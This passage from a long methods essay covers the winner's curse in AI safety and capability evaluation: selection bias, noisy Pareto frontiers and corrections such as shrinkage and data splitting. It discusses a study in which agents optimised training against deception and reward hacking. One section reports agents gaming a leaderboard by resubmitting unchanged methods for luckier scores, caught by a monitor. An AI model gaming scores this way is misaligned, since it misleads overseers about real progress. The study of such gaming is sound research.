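| 2 points | 3.4% | 6.9% | 3.5 points |

In the last row, the selected checkpoint's true safety advantage over the average checkpoint is about 3 points, but its measured advantage is more than twice that.

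What counts as error also depends on the claim. Suppose the 2-point spread in the last row comes entirely from the seed. The chosen model is then truly safer, and a developer who ships that exact model gets a rate of 6.9%, but someone who retrains with the same hyperparameters and a new seed should expect 10%. Testing on more prompts would bring the measured rate closer to 6.9% but would not change the rate expected from retraining. Random variation between checkpoints of one run causes the same problem. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures a benchmark's noise by how much its score varies during training, and finds that averaging out this variation improves predictions of large models' performance from small ones.

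### A frontier made of noise

With two measures, the winner's curse can make a trade-off curve appear where none exists. Suppose the fifty checkpoints are also equally capable, each with a true solve rate of 60% on mathematics problems. The researcher measures this rate on 500 problems, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The true frontier is a single point, because all fifty checkpoints have a true capability of 60 and a true safety of 90.

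To find the expected number of points on the observed frontier, sort the checkpoints from the highest measured capability to the lowest. A checkpoint is on the frontier if its measured safety is higher than that of every checkpoint before it in the list. If the errors on the two tests are independent, the safety scores are in random order along this list. The i-th checkpoint therefore has a chance of 1/i of being the safest so far, and the expected number of frontier points is

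1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K.

If scores on the two tests are independent, the expected number of checkpoints on the Pareto frontier is 2.9 for 10 checkpoints, 4.5 for 50 and 5.2 for 100. With 50 checkpoints, the chance that one leads on both tests, and is therefore the only frontier point, is 1 in 50.

The highest capability score among the fifty checkpoints would be about 65, and that checkpoint's expected safety would be 90. The highest safety score would be about 95, and that checkpoint's expected capability would be 60. The frontier would seem to show that giving up 5 points of capability gains 5 points of safety, although no such trade exists among the checkpoints. The downward slope is not evidence of a trade-off, because any frontier with more than one distinct point slopes downward by definition.

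The result does not depend on the shape of the errors. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) notes that any independent measures with continuous distributions reduce to the case of uniform random points. With two measures, the expected number of points on the frontier then grows like the logarithm of the total number of points. More measures raise this number, and ties change it slightly because real test scores move in small steps. Trimming the frontier to its convex hull removes only some of the false points. In experiments with uniform random points, *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) found that a weighted sum can still select about 70% of the frontier.

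### What weakens the effect

Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts reduces the overstatement, because an unusually hard set of prompts lowers all the scores together without favouring any one checkpoint. If the errors in any two checkpoints' scores have a correlation of ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the 4.8 points in the fifty-checkpoint example become 2.4. If all fifty checkpoints fail on the same prompts, they tie and there is no winner's curse. Their measured rate may still be too high or too low, but selection adds no bias.

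Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to behave alike, so fifty checkpoints rarely amount to fifty independent tries. If they came from five runs and the ten checkpoints within each run gave identical responses, there would be only five independent tries, and the expected lowest rate would be 7.5% instead of 5.2%. Real sweeps usually fall between these two cases.

Public leaderboards show how much these factors can matter. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which two of 173 models tied for the lead at 79.2%. If all 173 models were equally good and had independent errors, the formula would put the leaders' overstatement at about 4.9 points. The paper estimates it at 0.9 points, because most of the models are well behind the leaders and all of them face the same tasks. Even so, 7 of the 13 increases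 in the benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

### What strengthens the effect

Small test sets make the errors larger. Xu and colleagues found the largest overstatement, 3.86 points, on a benchmark with only 50 tasks, and the smallest, 0.09 points, on one with 988. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. Reducing it to 1 point in the fifty-checkpoint example would take about 4,550 prompts per checkpoint.

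Rare failures cause a different problem. If every checkpoint has a true unsafe rate of 1%, the standard error on 200 prompts is only 0.7 points, but each checkpoint has a 13% chance of showing no failures. About seven of the fifty should therefore show none. A developer who looks for a checkpoint with no unsafe responses has a more than 99.9% chance of finding one, even if no checkpoint is safer than the rest.

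Model judges add more noise. Suppose a judge mislabels a random 10% of safe responses and a random 10% of unsafe ones. A true unsafe rate of 10% then shows up as 18%, and its standard error rises from 2.1 to 2.7 points. Real differences between checkpoints also shrink by a fifth on the judge's scale, so luck has more influence over which checkpoint scores best.

Averaging several judges reduces their random errors but not the biases they share. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges. A shared bias can change which checkpoint wins only if it raises some checkpoints' scores more than others, as a preference for a particular style of answer can. If all the judges rate polite answers as safer than they are, for example, selection will favour polite checkpoints, and testing on new prompts with the same judges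 will not reveal the error.

### Shrinking scores towards the average

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which combines each measured value with prior knowledge of how much the options are likely to differ. Hu and Tang (2026) apply this to systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model proposes K new versions of the current instruction, and the system keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current version. All K measured gains share one error, because they use the same prompts and the same current version for comparison, and each gain also has an error of its own.

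Let gₖ be the measured gain of candidate k, ḡ the average measured gain in the round, and μ the average true gain that earlier evidence would suggest. The best estimate of the true gain is

μ + h(gₖ − ḡ) + c(ḡ − μ),

where

- h = s² / (s² + σ_own²)
- c = s² / (s² + σ_own² + Kσ_shared²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true gains, and the two σ terms are the standard deviations of the two kinds of error. The factor h shrinks a candidate's lead over the others in its round. It is close to 1 when the true gains vary much more than the candidates' own errors, so the lead barely shrinks, and close to 0 when the true gains barely differ. The factor c shrinks the average of the whole round towards μ, more strongly when the shared error is large.

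For a sweep of checkpoints with no shared error, h and c are equal and the formula simplifies to μ + h(m − μ), where m is a checkpoint's measured score. We can estimate μ and h from the sweep. Suppose fifty measured unsafe rates have an average of 10% and a variance of 8.5 squared percentage points. If sampling noise has a standard deviation of 2.12 points, it accounts for 4.5 of that variance (2.12²). The remaining 4 comes from real differences between checkpoints, so h = 4/8.5 = 0.47. If the lowest measured rate is 3.4%, the corrected estimate is 10 − 0.47 × 6.6 = 6.9%.

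If the checkpoints are all equal, the measured variance will be close to 4.5, h close to zero, and every estimate close to 10%. Doing the same for capability collapses the false frontier almost to a point. However, this check cannot detect small differences, because the variance estimated from fifty checkpoints is typically off by about 20%, and chance alone can make identical checkpoints appear to differ a little.

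When every checkpoint is tested on the same number of prompts, shrinkage changes the reported score but not which checkpoint wins. With unequal numbers, it can change both. In a sweep with the same average and the same real differences between checkpoints, one that scores 4% on 100 prompts has an estimate of about 8.2% after shrinkage, while one that scores 5% on 1,000 prompts has an estimate of about 5.9%, so the second is the better choice.

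### When corrections help

Xu and colleagues correct the top score without assuming normally distributed errors. They draw a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, rank the models again, and record how far the new top model's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They repeat this thousands of times, average the excess and rescale it to the full number of tasks. Each sample contains fewer tasks than the benchmark (about 270 of 500 for SWE-bench Verified) because the ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, is unreliable when the leaders are nearly tied. The method accounts for errors that models share because all models are scored on the same sampled tasks.

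They tested the correction by ranking models on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, it reduced the winner's error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. They warn that it can overcorrect when real differences are about as large as the noise. The correction also treats each model's recorded answers as fixed, so it does not account for the variation from generating the answers again or rerunning a judge.

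Whether correcting the winning score is worthwhile depends on how close the options are. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 observations in total. When the options were equal or nearly so, the raw winning score was clearly too high. Cross-fitting had the least bias. It chooses an option on one half of the data, scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. When one option was better by 0.8 standard deviations of a single observation, the raw score was already accurate and corrections mostly added noise. With more data, a smaller gap would have the same effect. For choosing an option rather than estimating its value, the raw scores from all the data worked best whenever the options differed.

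A sweep of similar checkpoints is closer to the first case. Berman and colleagues also ran a simulation based on data from an online testing platform, with two to ten options and many effects that were small or zero. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's true value, and shrinkage gave the lowest average squared error. However, shrinkage can underrate an option that really is far better than the rest.

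Other methods correct the error bar instead of the score. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which widens every interval enough for all of them to contain their true values at once with 95% probability. For the fifty checkpoints, it widens the margin from about 4.2 points on either side to about 7.0. The interval around a measured rate of 5.2% then reaches 12.2% and includes the true 10%. However, Bonferroni widens the intervals by the same factor whether the fifty checkpoints are close competitors or one is much better than the other 49.

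*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) avoids this with the zoom correction, which allocates nearly all of the allowed error to the candidates that could plausibly have won. When all fifty checkpoints have similar unsafe rates, a simple version of the method gives the same interval as Bonferroni. If 45 of them had unsafe rates above 60%, the margin would be about 5.5 points, close to what Bonferroni would give for five checkpoints. With one clear winner, the margin approaches the ordinary 4.2 points. The method works however the candidates' errors depend on one another, and it extends to the top several candidates, which is useful for comparing a few finalists.

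All of these corrections need a complete record of the sweep. Someone who tries fifty checkpoints but analyses only the best ten will correct too little for luck. Luck also inflates the best score more for a method that has had more tries than its rival, a problem covered in a later section.

Repeated use of the same prompts is harder to correct for. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, models rewrote their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, using the same prompts throughout. With 16 prompts, the final score on those prompts exceeded accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and task. With 256 prompts, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A researcher who repeatedly adjusts a penalty weight while watching the same safety test faces a similar problem.

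Within a single round, shrinkage worked well. In one check with 16 prompts, it reduced the average overstatement of the winners' leads over the other candidates from 5.0 points to 0.6. Over whole runs, it removed most of the average overstatement but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points for individual combinations of model and task. Comparing candidates does not reveal an error they all share, so measuring that error requires prompts that were not used in the selection.

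## Choosing on one set of data and testing on another

The standard protection against the winner's curse is to choose a configuration on selection data, often called validation data, and then score it once on separate test data. The luck that helped the configuration win does not carry over to the test data, so its test score is correct on average. Karnik and Bansal chose their steering settings on test data, so their results lack this protection.

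Splitting the data works well when a fixed rule picks one configuration. It is harder with a frontier, because the selection data yield several configurations, some of which may dominate others on the test data.

### When the frontier changes on the test data

Suppose the scores of the six configurations in the earlier example came from selection data, and the researchers now score all six again on test data:

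| Configuration | Selection data (capability, safety) | Test data (capability, safety) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 70, 80 | 69, 81 |
| A2 | 66, 89 | 63, 86 |
| A3 | 60, 93 | 64, 90 |
| A4 | 64, 85 | 68, 87 |
| B1 | 68, 86 | 67, 84 |
| B2 | 61, 90 | 62, 89 |

Method A's frontier is A1, A2 and A3 on the selection data, but A3 dominates A2 on the test data. A developer who chose A2 over A3 for its six extra points of capability on the selection data would get a model that is less capable and less safe than A3. Method B's two configurations still form a frontier on the test data.

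A search is usually scored by the hypervolume of its frontier. Feurer and colleagues point out in *Mind the Gap* that this doesn't work here, because the configurations the search returned no longer form a frontier on the test data. The obvious fix is to drop the configurations that are dominated on the test data. For method A, this leaves A1 and A3, with a hypervolume of 335 measured from the reference point (50, 70).

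Feurer and colleagues raise two objections to this repair. First, it makes the method look better than it is. A developer has only the selection scores when choosing and could well have chosen A2, but the re-filtered frontier leaves out exactly the choices that turned out badly.

Second, it leaks information from the test data and rewards a method for returning many models. If method A also returns A4, its re-filtered hypervolume rises from 335 to 359, although no one relying on the selection scores would have released A4. In an extreme case, a method could return all fifty of the identical checkpoints from the previous section. On a test set of the same size, the checkpoints that scored highest by chance on each measure would alone give a hypervolume of about 340, while returning only one of the fifty would give about 200.

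### Optimistic and pessimistic frontiers

Feurer and colleagues propose keeping the set of configurations that the selection data produced and computing two frontiers from it:

- The optimistic frontier contains the returned configurations that no other returned configuration dominates on the test data.
- The pessimistic frontier contains the returned configurations that dominate no other returned configuration on the test data.

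The approximation gap is the hypervolume of the optimistic frontier minus that of the pessimistic one. For method A, the optimistic frontier consists of A1 and A3 and has a hypervolume of 335. The pessimistic frontier consists of A1 and A2 and has a hypervolume of 274, so the gap is 61. A1 is on both frontiers because it neither dominates nor is dominated by another returned configuration. For method B, the two frontiers are the same, with a hypervolume of 298, so the gap is zero.

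One method beats another if its pessimistic hypervolume is larger than the other's optimistic one. Here B's 298 lies between A's 274 and 335, so neither method beats the other, whereas simple re-filtering would have favored A. A stricter test requires one method's pessimistic frontier to dominate the other's optimistic frontier. Feurer and colleagues also compare the gap between each method's two hypervolumes and treat a smaller gap as a sign of a more stable search.

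Returning many models no longer gives a method an advantage under this scheme, because each extra model may do poorly on the test data and lower the pessimistic frontier. But a small gap is weak evidence on its own. Method B's gap is zero because neither of its two configurations dominates the other on the test data, yet its hypervolume fell from 332 on the selection data to 298 on the test data. A method that returns a single configuration always has a gap of zero. Papers should therefore report the drop from selection to test data alongside the gap.

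### A random forest against a linear model

Feurer and colleagues tried the protocol on two classifiers, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a linear model. The data were 1,000 credit records, 30% of them in the positive class, with 600 for training, 200 for selection and 200 for testing. The two measures were precision, the share of records labelled positive that really are positive, and recall, the share of positive records that the model finds. They tuned each classifier by random search with 50, 100, 200 and 500 trials. The test columns give the pessimistic and optimistic hypervolumes:

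| Trials | Forest, selection | Forest, test | Forest, gap | Linear, selection | Linear, test | Linear, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 to 0.583 | 0.018 | 0.580 | 0.597 to 0.599 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597 to 0.613 | 0.016 | 0.594 | 0.563 to 0.580 | 0.017 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 to 0.627 | 0.021 | 0.633 | 0.586 to 0.599 | 0.013 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 to 0.638 | 0.066 | 0.634 | 0.564 to 0.592 | 0.028 |

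The hypervolume on the selection data rises with every increase in trials, as it must when a search only adds points. The test results do not always improve. Between 200 and 500 trials, the forest's pessimistic hypervolume on the test data fell from 0.606 to 0.572 while its optimistic one rose, and the gap between them tripled to 0.066, about a tenth of the optimistic hypervolume. Between 50 and 500 trials, the linear model's pessimistic hypervolume fell from 0.597 to 0.564 and its optimistic one from 0.599 to 0.592. Someone who saw only the selection scores would have thought that both searches were still improving.

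The linear model wins at 50 trials and the forest at 200. Feurer and colleagues report that they could not pick a winner at 100 or 500. The result at 100 looks like a mistake, because the forest's pessimistic hypervolume (0.597) is larger than the linear model's optimistic one (0.580), so the forest wins by their own criterion. At 500 trials, the largest search, the ranges do overlap and the comparison remains undecided.

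Even at 200 trials, the forest leads only in hypervolume. Some of the linear model's configurations are not dominated by any of the forest's, so Feurer and colleagues decline to call the forest better in general.

These results show that the problem occurs, but not how common it is, because they come from one dataset and one split. Feurer and colleagues chose the dataset partly because it is small and gives variable results, and they list repeated runs and cross-validation as future work. Recall on the test data is computed from about 60 positive records, so a recall of 70% has a standard error of about 6 points. But safety tests with 200 prompts are about as small, so similar instability in them would not be surprising.

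### Why a point on the measured frontier can be far from the true one

More data makes each score more accurate, but parts of the observed frontier may still be far from the true one. Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, prove that with enough data, every solution on the true frontier can be approximated by one on the observed frontier, but not the reverse.

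They work with losses, so lower is better. Let L(h) be the true loss of model h on some objective and L̂(h) its measured loss. Assume that with high probability the two differ by at most C for every model at once. Now take any model h* on the true frontier. Some model ĥ on the observed frontier has measured losses at least as good as those of h* on every objective, so for each objective

L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + C ≤ L̂(h*) + C ≤ L(h*) + 2C.

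For every truly optimal trade-off, the observed frontier therefore contains one that is at most 2C worse on each objective. This guarantee can be loose. For the fifty checkpoints, the margins that hold for all of them on both tests at once are about 7.5 points, so the trade-off on the observed frontier could be as much as 15 points worse on each objective.

The reverse does not hold, because a model on the observed frontier may be far from every truly optimal model on at least one objective. Súkeník and Lampert show this with labels decided by coin flips. The classifiers are step functions, and the two objectives are to minimize the number of jumps and the error rate. Every classifier has a true error rate of one half, so only those with no jumps are truly optimal. But on any finite sample, extra jumps allow a better fit to the noise, so the observed frontier includes classifiers with many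 jumps and no better true accuracy.

The same can happen with a safety penalty that reduces capability without improving safety. Suppose the heaviest penalty lowers capability by 20 points, and its checkpoint happens to score highest on safety, by a tenth of a point. No other checkpoint dominates it, so it stays on the observed frontier. Testing on more prompts makes such false leads smaller but doesn't eliminate them, and a lead of any size keeps a checkpoint on the frontier.

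The theory does guarantee that each model on the observed frontier is close to the true optimum on at least one objective, but a developer may need a model that does well on two. A stronger guarantee holds if the true frontier has a particular shape, roughly one that runs from zero loss on one objective to zero loss on the other. Súkeník and Lampert do not expect most real problems to meet that condition. When it fails, they recommend evaluating the candidates further, for example on validation data.

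Choosing by a fixed weighted sum avoids the asymmetry. The model with the best measured sum is close to the best possible on that sum, and this holds for all weightings at once. In the penalty example, any weighting that gives capability a reasonable weight rules out the checkpoint that lost 20 points.

### Three layers of data in a safety study

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used separate data for choosing and testing in a search far larger than most sweeps. In this Anthropic study, AI agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, one kind at a time. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and posted them to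 a shared leaderboard.

The study used four kinds of test, each for a different purpose:

| Test | Purpose | What the agents could see |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks | To rank methods | Names and scores, but no test examples |
| Three capability benchmarks | To reject methods that damage the model | Whether the method passed |
| One held-out safety benchmark | To choose among the top three methods | Nothing |
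| Petri audits | To test the chosen method | Nothing |

Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to test the same underlying behaviour as the others but with different scenarios, subject matter or format. For deception, the agents optimised for three parts of the MASK benchmark, and the held-out benchmark was DeceptionBench. In Petri, an auditing tool, one AI model invents a scenario meant to provoke the bad behaviour and plays it out with the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst.

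The ranking score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes. On each benchmark it is

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. Raising a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents optimised the geometric mean of these fractions, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A later section compares this with other ways of combining benchmarks.

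Chen and colleagues state which data they used for each decision. They used the held-out benchmark to choose among the top three methods, so they treat it as validation data for that choice and Petri as the test. For results on the held-out benchmark, they report the method that was already first on the leaderboard, so those results are also free of selection.

### What the capability check can detect

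A method failed the capability check only if its 95% confidence interval on one of the three capability benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's. This is a lenient test. MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, had 300 questions. At 60% accuracy, each interval extends about 5.5 points either way, so a method could drop about 11 points on MMLU before failing. Testing the difference between the two scores directly would detect a drop of about 8 points, and comparing the two models' answers question by question would usually detect smaller drops.

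Chen and colleagues calculate that drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points could pass, and say that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop passed on its own, but together they are hard to attribute to chance. If the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall about once in a thousand studies. (The ten runs share five base models, so the true probability is somewhat higher.)

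The abstract of one version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes the methods as "preserving general capability". The other version's abstract has "largely preserving", which fits these numbers better.

### Results on the ten failures

These are the scores of the best method for each failure, with the number of methods in each search as Chen and colleagues report it:

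| Failure | Methods | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

All of these scores come from the selection data. When comparing the agents with human researchers, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average over several runs, compared with 82% in the run above. This suggests that another search would do about as well on the same benchmarks, but the average is still biased upwards because each run also ended with the best of many scores.

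The cleaner evidence comes from data not used in the ranking. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. Under Petri, the chosen method was safer than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in these conversations, so any bias it has affects all the Petri results.

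Beating the untrained model is a modest standard after 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also checked whether the leaders were better than methods further down the leaderboard. For two failures, they ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods from different positions (lower scores are safer):

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
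| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner did no better than a method from the middle of the leaderboard. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method improved by 6.2 points, compared with the winner's 6.6. The search clearly found useful methods, but the ranking among the better half may have mostly reflected luck or how well the methods suited these particular benchmarks. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because four methods for each of two failures are too few to answer it.

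In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways of training an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, which made Petri the selection data, so the 65% is less reliable than the Petri results for the ten failures.

### Agents that resubmitted the same model

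Some agents exploited the noise in the scores by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. A monitor flagged 39 of about 1,600 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were such reruns. One agent reasoned that repeating a method was rational because "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

The agent was right about the incentive to rerun an unchanged method. The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, so extra submissions raise the result without improving the model. Feurer and colleagues found the same fault in re-filtering, but here it occurs on the selection data. One rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, though none of the flagged methods became the one that Chen and colleagues report. A leaderboard could remove the incentive by averaging all the scores of an unchanged method instead of keeping the highest.

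A human researcher who reruns a disappointing evaluation and keeps the better result does the same thing, usually without a monitor reading along.

### Is it worth splitting a small test set?

Good safety prompts are scarce. The benchmarks in the Anthropic study averaged about 200 test examples, with a minimum of 25. Splitting a set this small makes both the choice and the final score noisier, so a researcher might reasonably prefer to use every prompt for both choosing and scoring.

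The fifty-checkpoint example gives an idea of the cost. Suppose the true unsafe rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and there are 400 prompts in total:

| Use of the 400 prompts | True rate of the chosen checkpoint | Reported rate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 for choosing and reporting | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| 200 for choosing, 200 for reporting | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Splitting the data leads to a checkpoint that is half a point worse, but it removes a 2-point bias from the reported rate. The new rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a single result can still be well off, though not in a predictable direction.

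A developer who only wants the safest checkpoint and won't publish results is better off using all the prompts to choose it. Shrinkage, described in the previous section, would also correct the 4.4% to about 6.4% without a split, but it relies on assumptions about how the true rates vary. A paper that compares methods has a stronger reason to split, because the error depends on how many configurations each method had and how much those configurations differ, so it may not cancel out in the comparison.

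### Re-measuring only the chosen points

A third option is to choose on all the existing prompts and then score only the chosen configurations on new ones. This takes little extra computing time. Testing fifty checkpoints on 400 prompts requires 20,000 responses, and testing three finalists on 1,000 new prompts adds only 3,000, while reducing the standard error of each rate to about 0.8 points. Writing the new prompts is most of the work, although using an auditor model that generates its own scenarios, as in Petri, reduces it.

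The ends of a frontier will usually move inwards the most, because each had the highest score on one of the tests. If the researchers then use the fresh scores to pick the best of three finalists, they introduce a new but small winner's curse, at most about 0.65 points here. They should report every configuration they re-measured, including any that turn out to be dominated, because dropping those would repeat the mistake of re-filtering on test data.

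Re-measuring only the configurations on the frontier misses any good configuration that scored poorly by chance in the first round. Researchers can reduce that risk by also re-measuring a few that narrowly missed the frontier, provided they decide how many before seeing the new scores.

Fresh scores are especially useful when the selection rule includes a minimum standard. A search for the best configuration that passes a noisy check tends to select one that barely passes, sometimes by luck. In two further searches, Chen and colleagues rejected any model that refused harmless requests significantly more than the untrained one. On a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner out of 227 submissions passed this check by 0.001 on a ten-point scale, and they note that the verdict "carries real measurement noise". Feurer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hernández-Lobato and co-authors that addressed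 this problem by evaluating the final recommendation several times and counting any violation of the constraint as complete failure.

A developer can also require evidence that a model meets the safety floor. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) treats hyperparameter selection as minimizing one risk while keeping another below a limit. If the limit is an unsafe rate of 5%, a developer who tests on 200 fresh prompts can be 95% confident that the true rate is below it only if at most 4 responses (2%) are unsafe. A measured rate of 4.5% would not be enough.

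Retesting on new prompts from the same benchmark removes the luck of the particular prompts, but it does not show whether an improvement extends beyond that benchmark. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there, 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third. They argue that their agents could not overfit a benchmark because the agents never saw its test examples, yet the improvement largely failed to carry over to the other two. Testing only on fresh prompts from the first benchmark would probably have confirmed most of the 70.9% and missed this failure.

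## How keeping only Pareto-optimal points can favour a method

Retesting on new prompts corrects a lucky score, but it does not make up for an unequal search. If researchers try more configurations of one method than of another, the method with the larger sweep can have the better frontier even though its typical configuration is no better. The argument has three premises:

- A frontier keeps a method's most favourable scores and drops the rest.
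- The most favourable of several scores tends to be more extreme when there are more scores, or when they vary more.
- Methods differ in how many configurations researchers try and in how much the scores vary.

It follows that two equally good methods can have very different frontiers.

Suppose two methods have the same distribution of scores, but one was swept over 10 configurations and the other over 100. Each of the 110 configurations is equally likely to have the highest safety score, so that score comes from the larger sweep 91% of the time (100/110). The same holds for capability. If safety and capability scores are independent, the larger sweep holds both ends of the combined frontier 83% of the time. In about 60% of such comparisons, the smaller sweep has no point on the combined frontier, so its method looks worse everywhere even though the two are equally good.

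Keeping only Pareto-optimal points also favours methods whose scores vary more. Suppose two methods each have 20 configurations and an average safety score of 85, with standard deviations of 2 and 4 points. Their safest configurations should score about 88.7 and 92.5, respectively. Their least safe ones should score about 81.3 and 77.5, but a frontier normally leaves those out.

### Luck and search

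A larger sweep offers more chances of a lucky measurement and more chances of finding a model that really is better. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the true unsafe rates of configurations average 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that researchers test each configuration on 200 prompts. The expected results for the two sweep sizes are roughly these:

| Configurations tried | Lowest measured unsafe rate | True rate of that configuration |
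|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 6.6% |

The larger sweep appears to lead by 2.8 points. Retesting both winners on many new prompts would reduce the lead to 1.3 points, because the other 1.5 points came from luck.

The remaining 1.3 points are a real gain for a developer who ships the winning model. But they come from trying ten times as many configurations, and the other method would on average get the same result with 90 more tries. The plot does not show how many configurations each method tried, since a point found on the third attempt looks the same as one found on the hundredth.

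### Saving more checkpoints

Saving ten checkpoints per run gives a method ten candidates for little extra training compute. The extra candidates can matter a lot in adversarial training, which teaches an image classifier to resist small changes designed to fool it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust error, the share of such altered images that the classifier gets wrong, reaches a minimum on test images partway through training and then rises again.

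TRADES, then a recent method, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Researchers generally saw this as a substantial improvement over standard adversarial training. But the figure came from an intermediate checkpoint with the best score on the test set. In their own runs, Rice and colleagues measured these robust errors:

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
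|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 44.1% | 50.6% |

The best TRADES checkpoint beats the standard method's final checkpoint by 7.3 points. The two methods differ by less than a point when both are compared at their best checkpoints, or both at their final ones. With the network and attack from the TRADES paper, the standard method's best checkpoint reached 42.3%, slightly better than the published TRADES result. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of almost all recent improvements to adversarial training.

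Early stopping made the models better, and little of the gain was due to luck. In an experiment with a smaller network, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to choose the checkpoint. That checkpoint had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best there. Choosing on test data therefore lowered the error by only 0.2 points. The standard method had been at a disadvantage because nobody had searched its checkpoints.

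Early stopping on validation data later became the default in this field, according to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). The same paper found that early stopping matters much less when researchers add 20 million generated images to the training data, because the best model then appears at the end of training. Using the last checkpoint for every method is therefore also unfair, since it penalises methods that peak early. It is fairer to save checkpoints equally often for every method and choose among them by the same rule.

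### Sweeping more hyperparameters

Tuning can also reverse the order of two methods. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten algorithms that learn to act from recorded behaviour, such as a robot's past movements. They used up to 114 datasets and compared some of the results with the original implementations at the recommended or closest available settings. After tuning, the algorithm IQL overtook BCQ on both of the study's summary measures across 49 shared datasets. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, often appears near the bottom of an earlier leaderboard, but Omi and colleagues found it substantially more competitive once tuned.

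Sweeping the hyperparameters of a proposed safety method while running the baseline at default settings risks the same mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, warns that such a comparison measures tuning effort as much as algorithm quality.

A sweep can have enough trials and still cover too narrow a range of hyperparameters. Omi and colleagues tested for this by counting how often a configuration had a hyperparameter near the edge of its allowed range. If good settings lay beyond the edge, the best trials should cluster near it. The top 10% of trials were near an edge barely more often than trials in general, with a median difference of 0.1 percentage points. Safety researchers could run the same check on each method's sweep without any extra training.

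### Varying more between runs

A method that varies more between seeds has more extreme best runs, so a frontier built from all the seeds can favour the less reliable method.

Results in safety work can differ greatly between seeds. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares ways to keep reinforcement learning from making a model misaligned. Instruction-following improved steadily in every run, but misalignment varied so much between seeds that the paper describes the mean as an average over qualitatively different outcomes. Keeping only the best seed could make a method that sometimes fails completely look like a success.

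Variation within a run has the same effect. Rice and colleagues tried adding automatically labelled images to adversarial training. Robust error averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, about the same as with early stopping alone, but it fluctuated widely and the best checkpoint reached 40.2%. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the standard error of each measurement is about half a point, and most of that 7-point difference must be real. A developer can benefit from such fluctuations by testing every checkpoint, but not by training once and keeping the last one.

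### Comparing a single point with a curve

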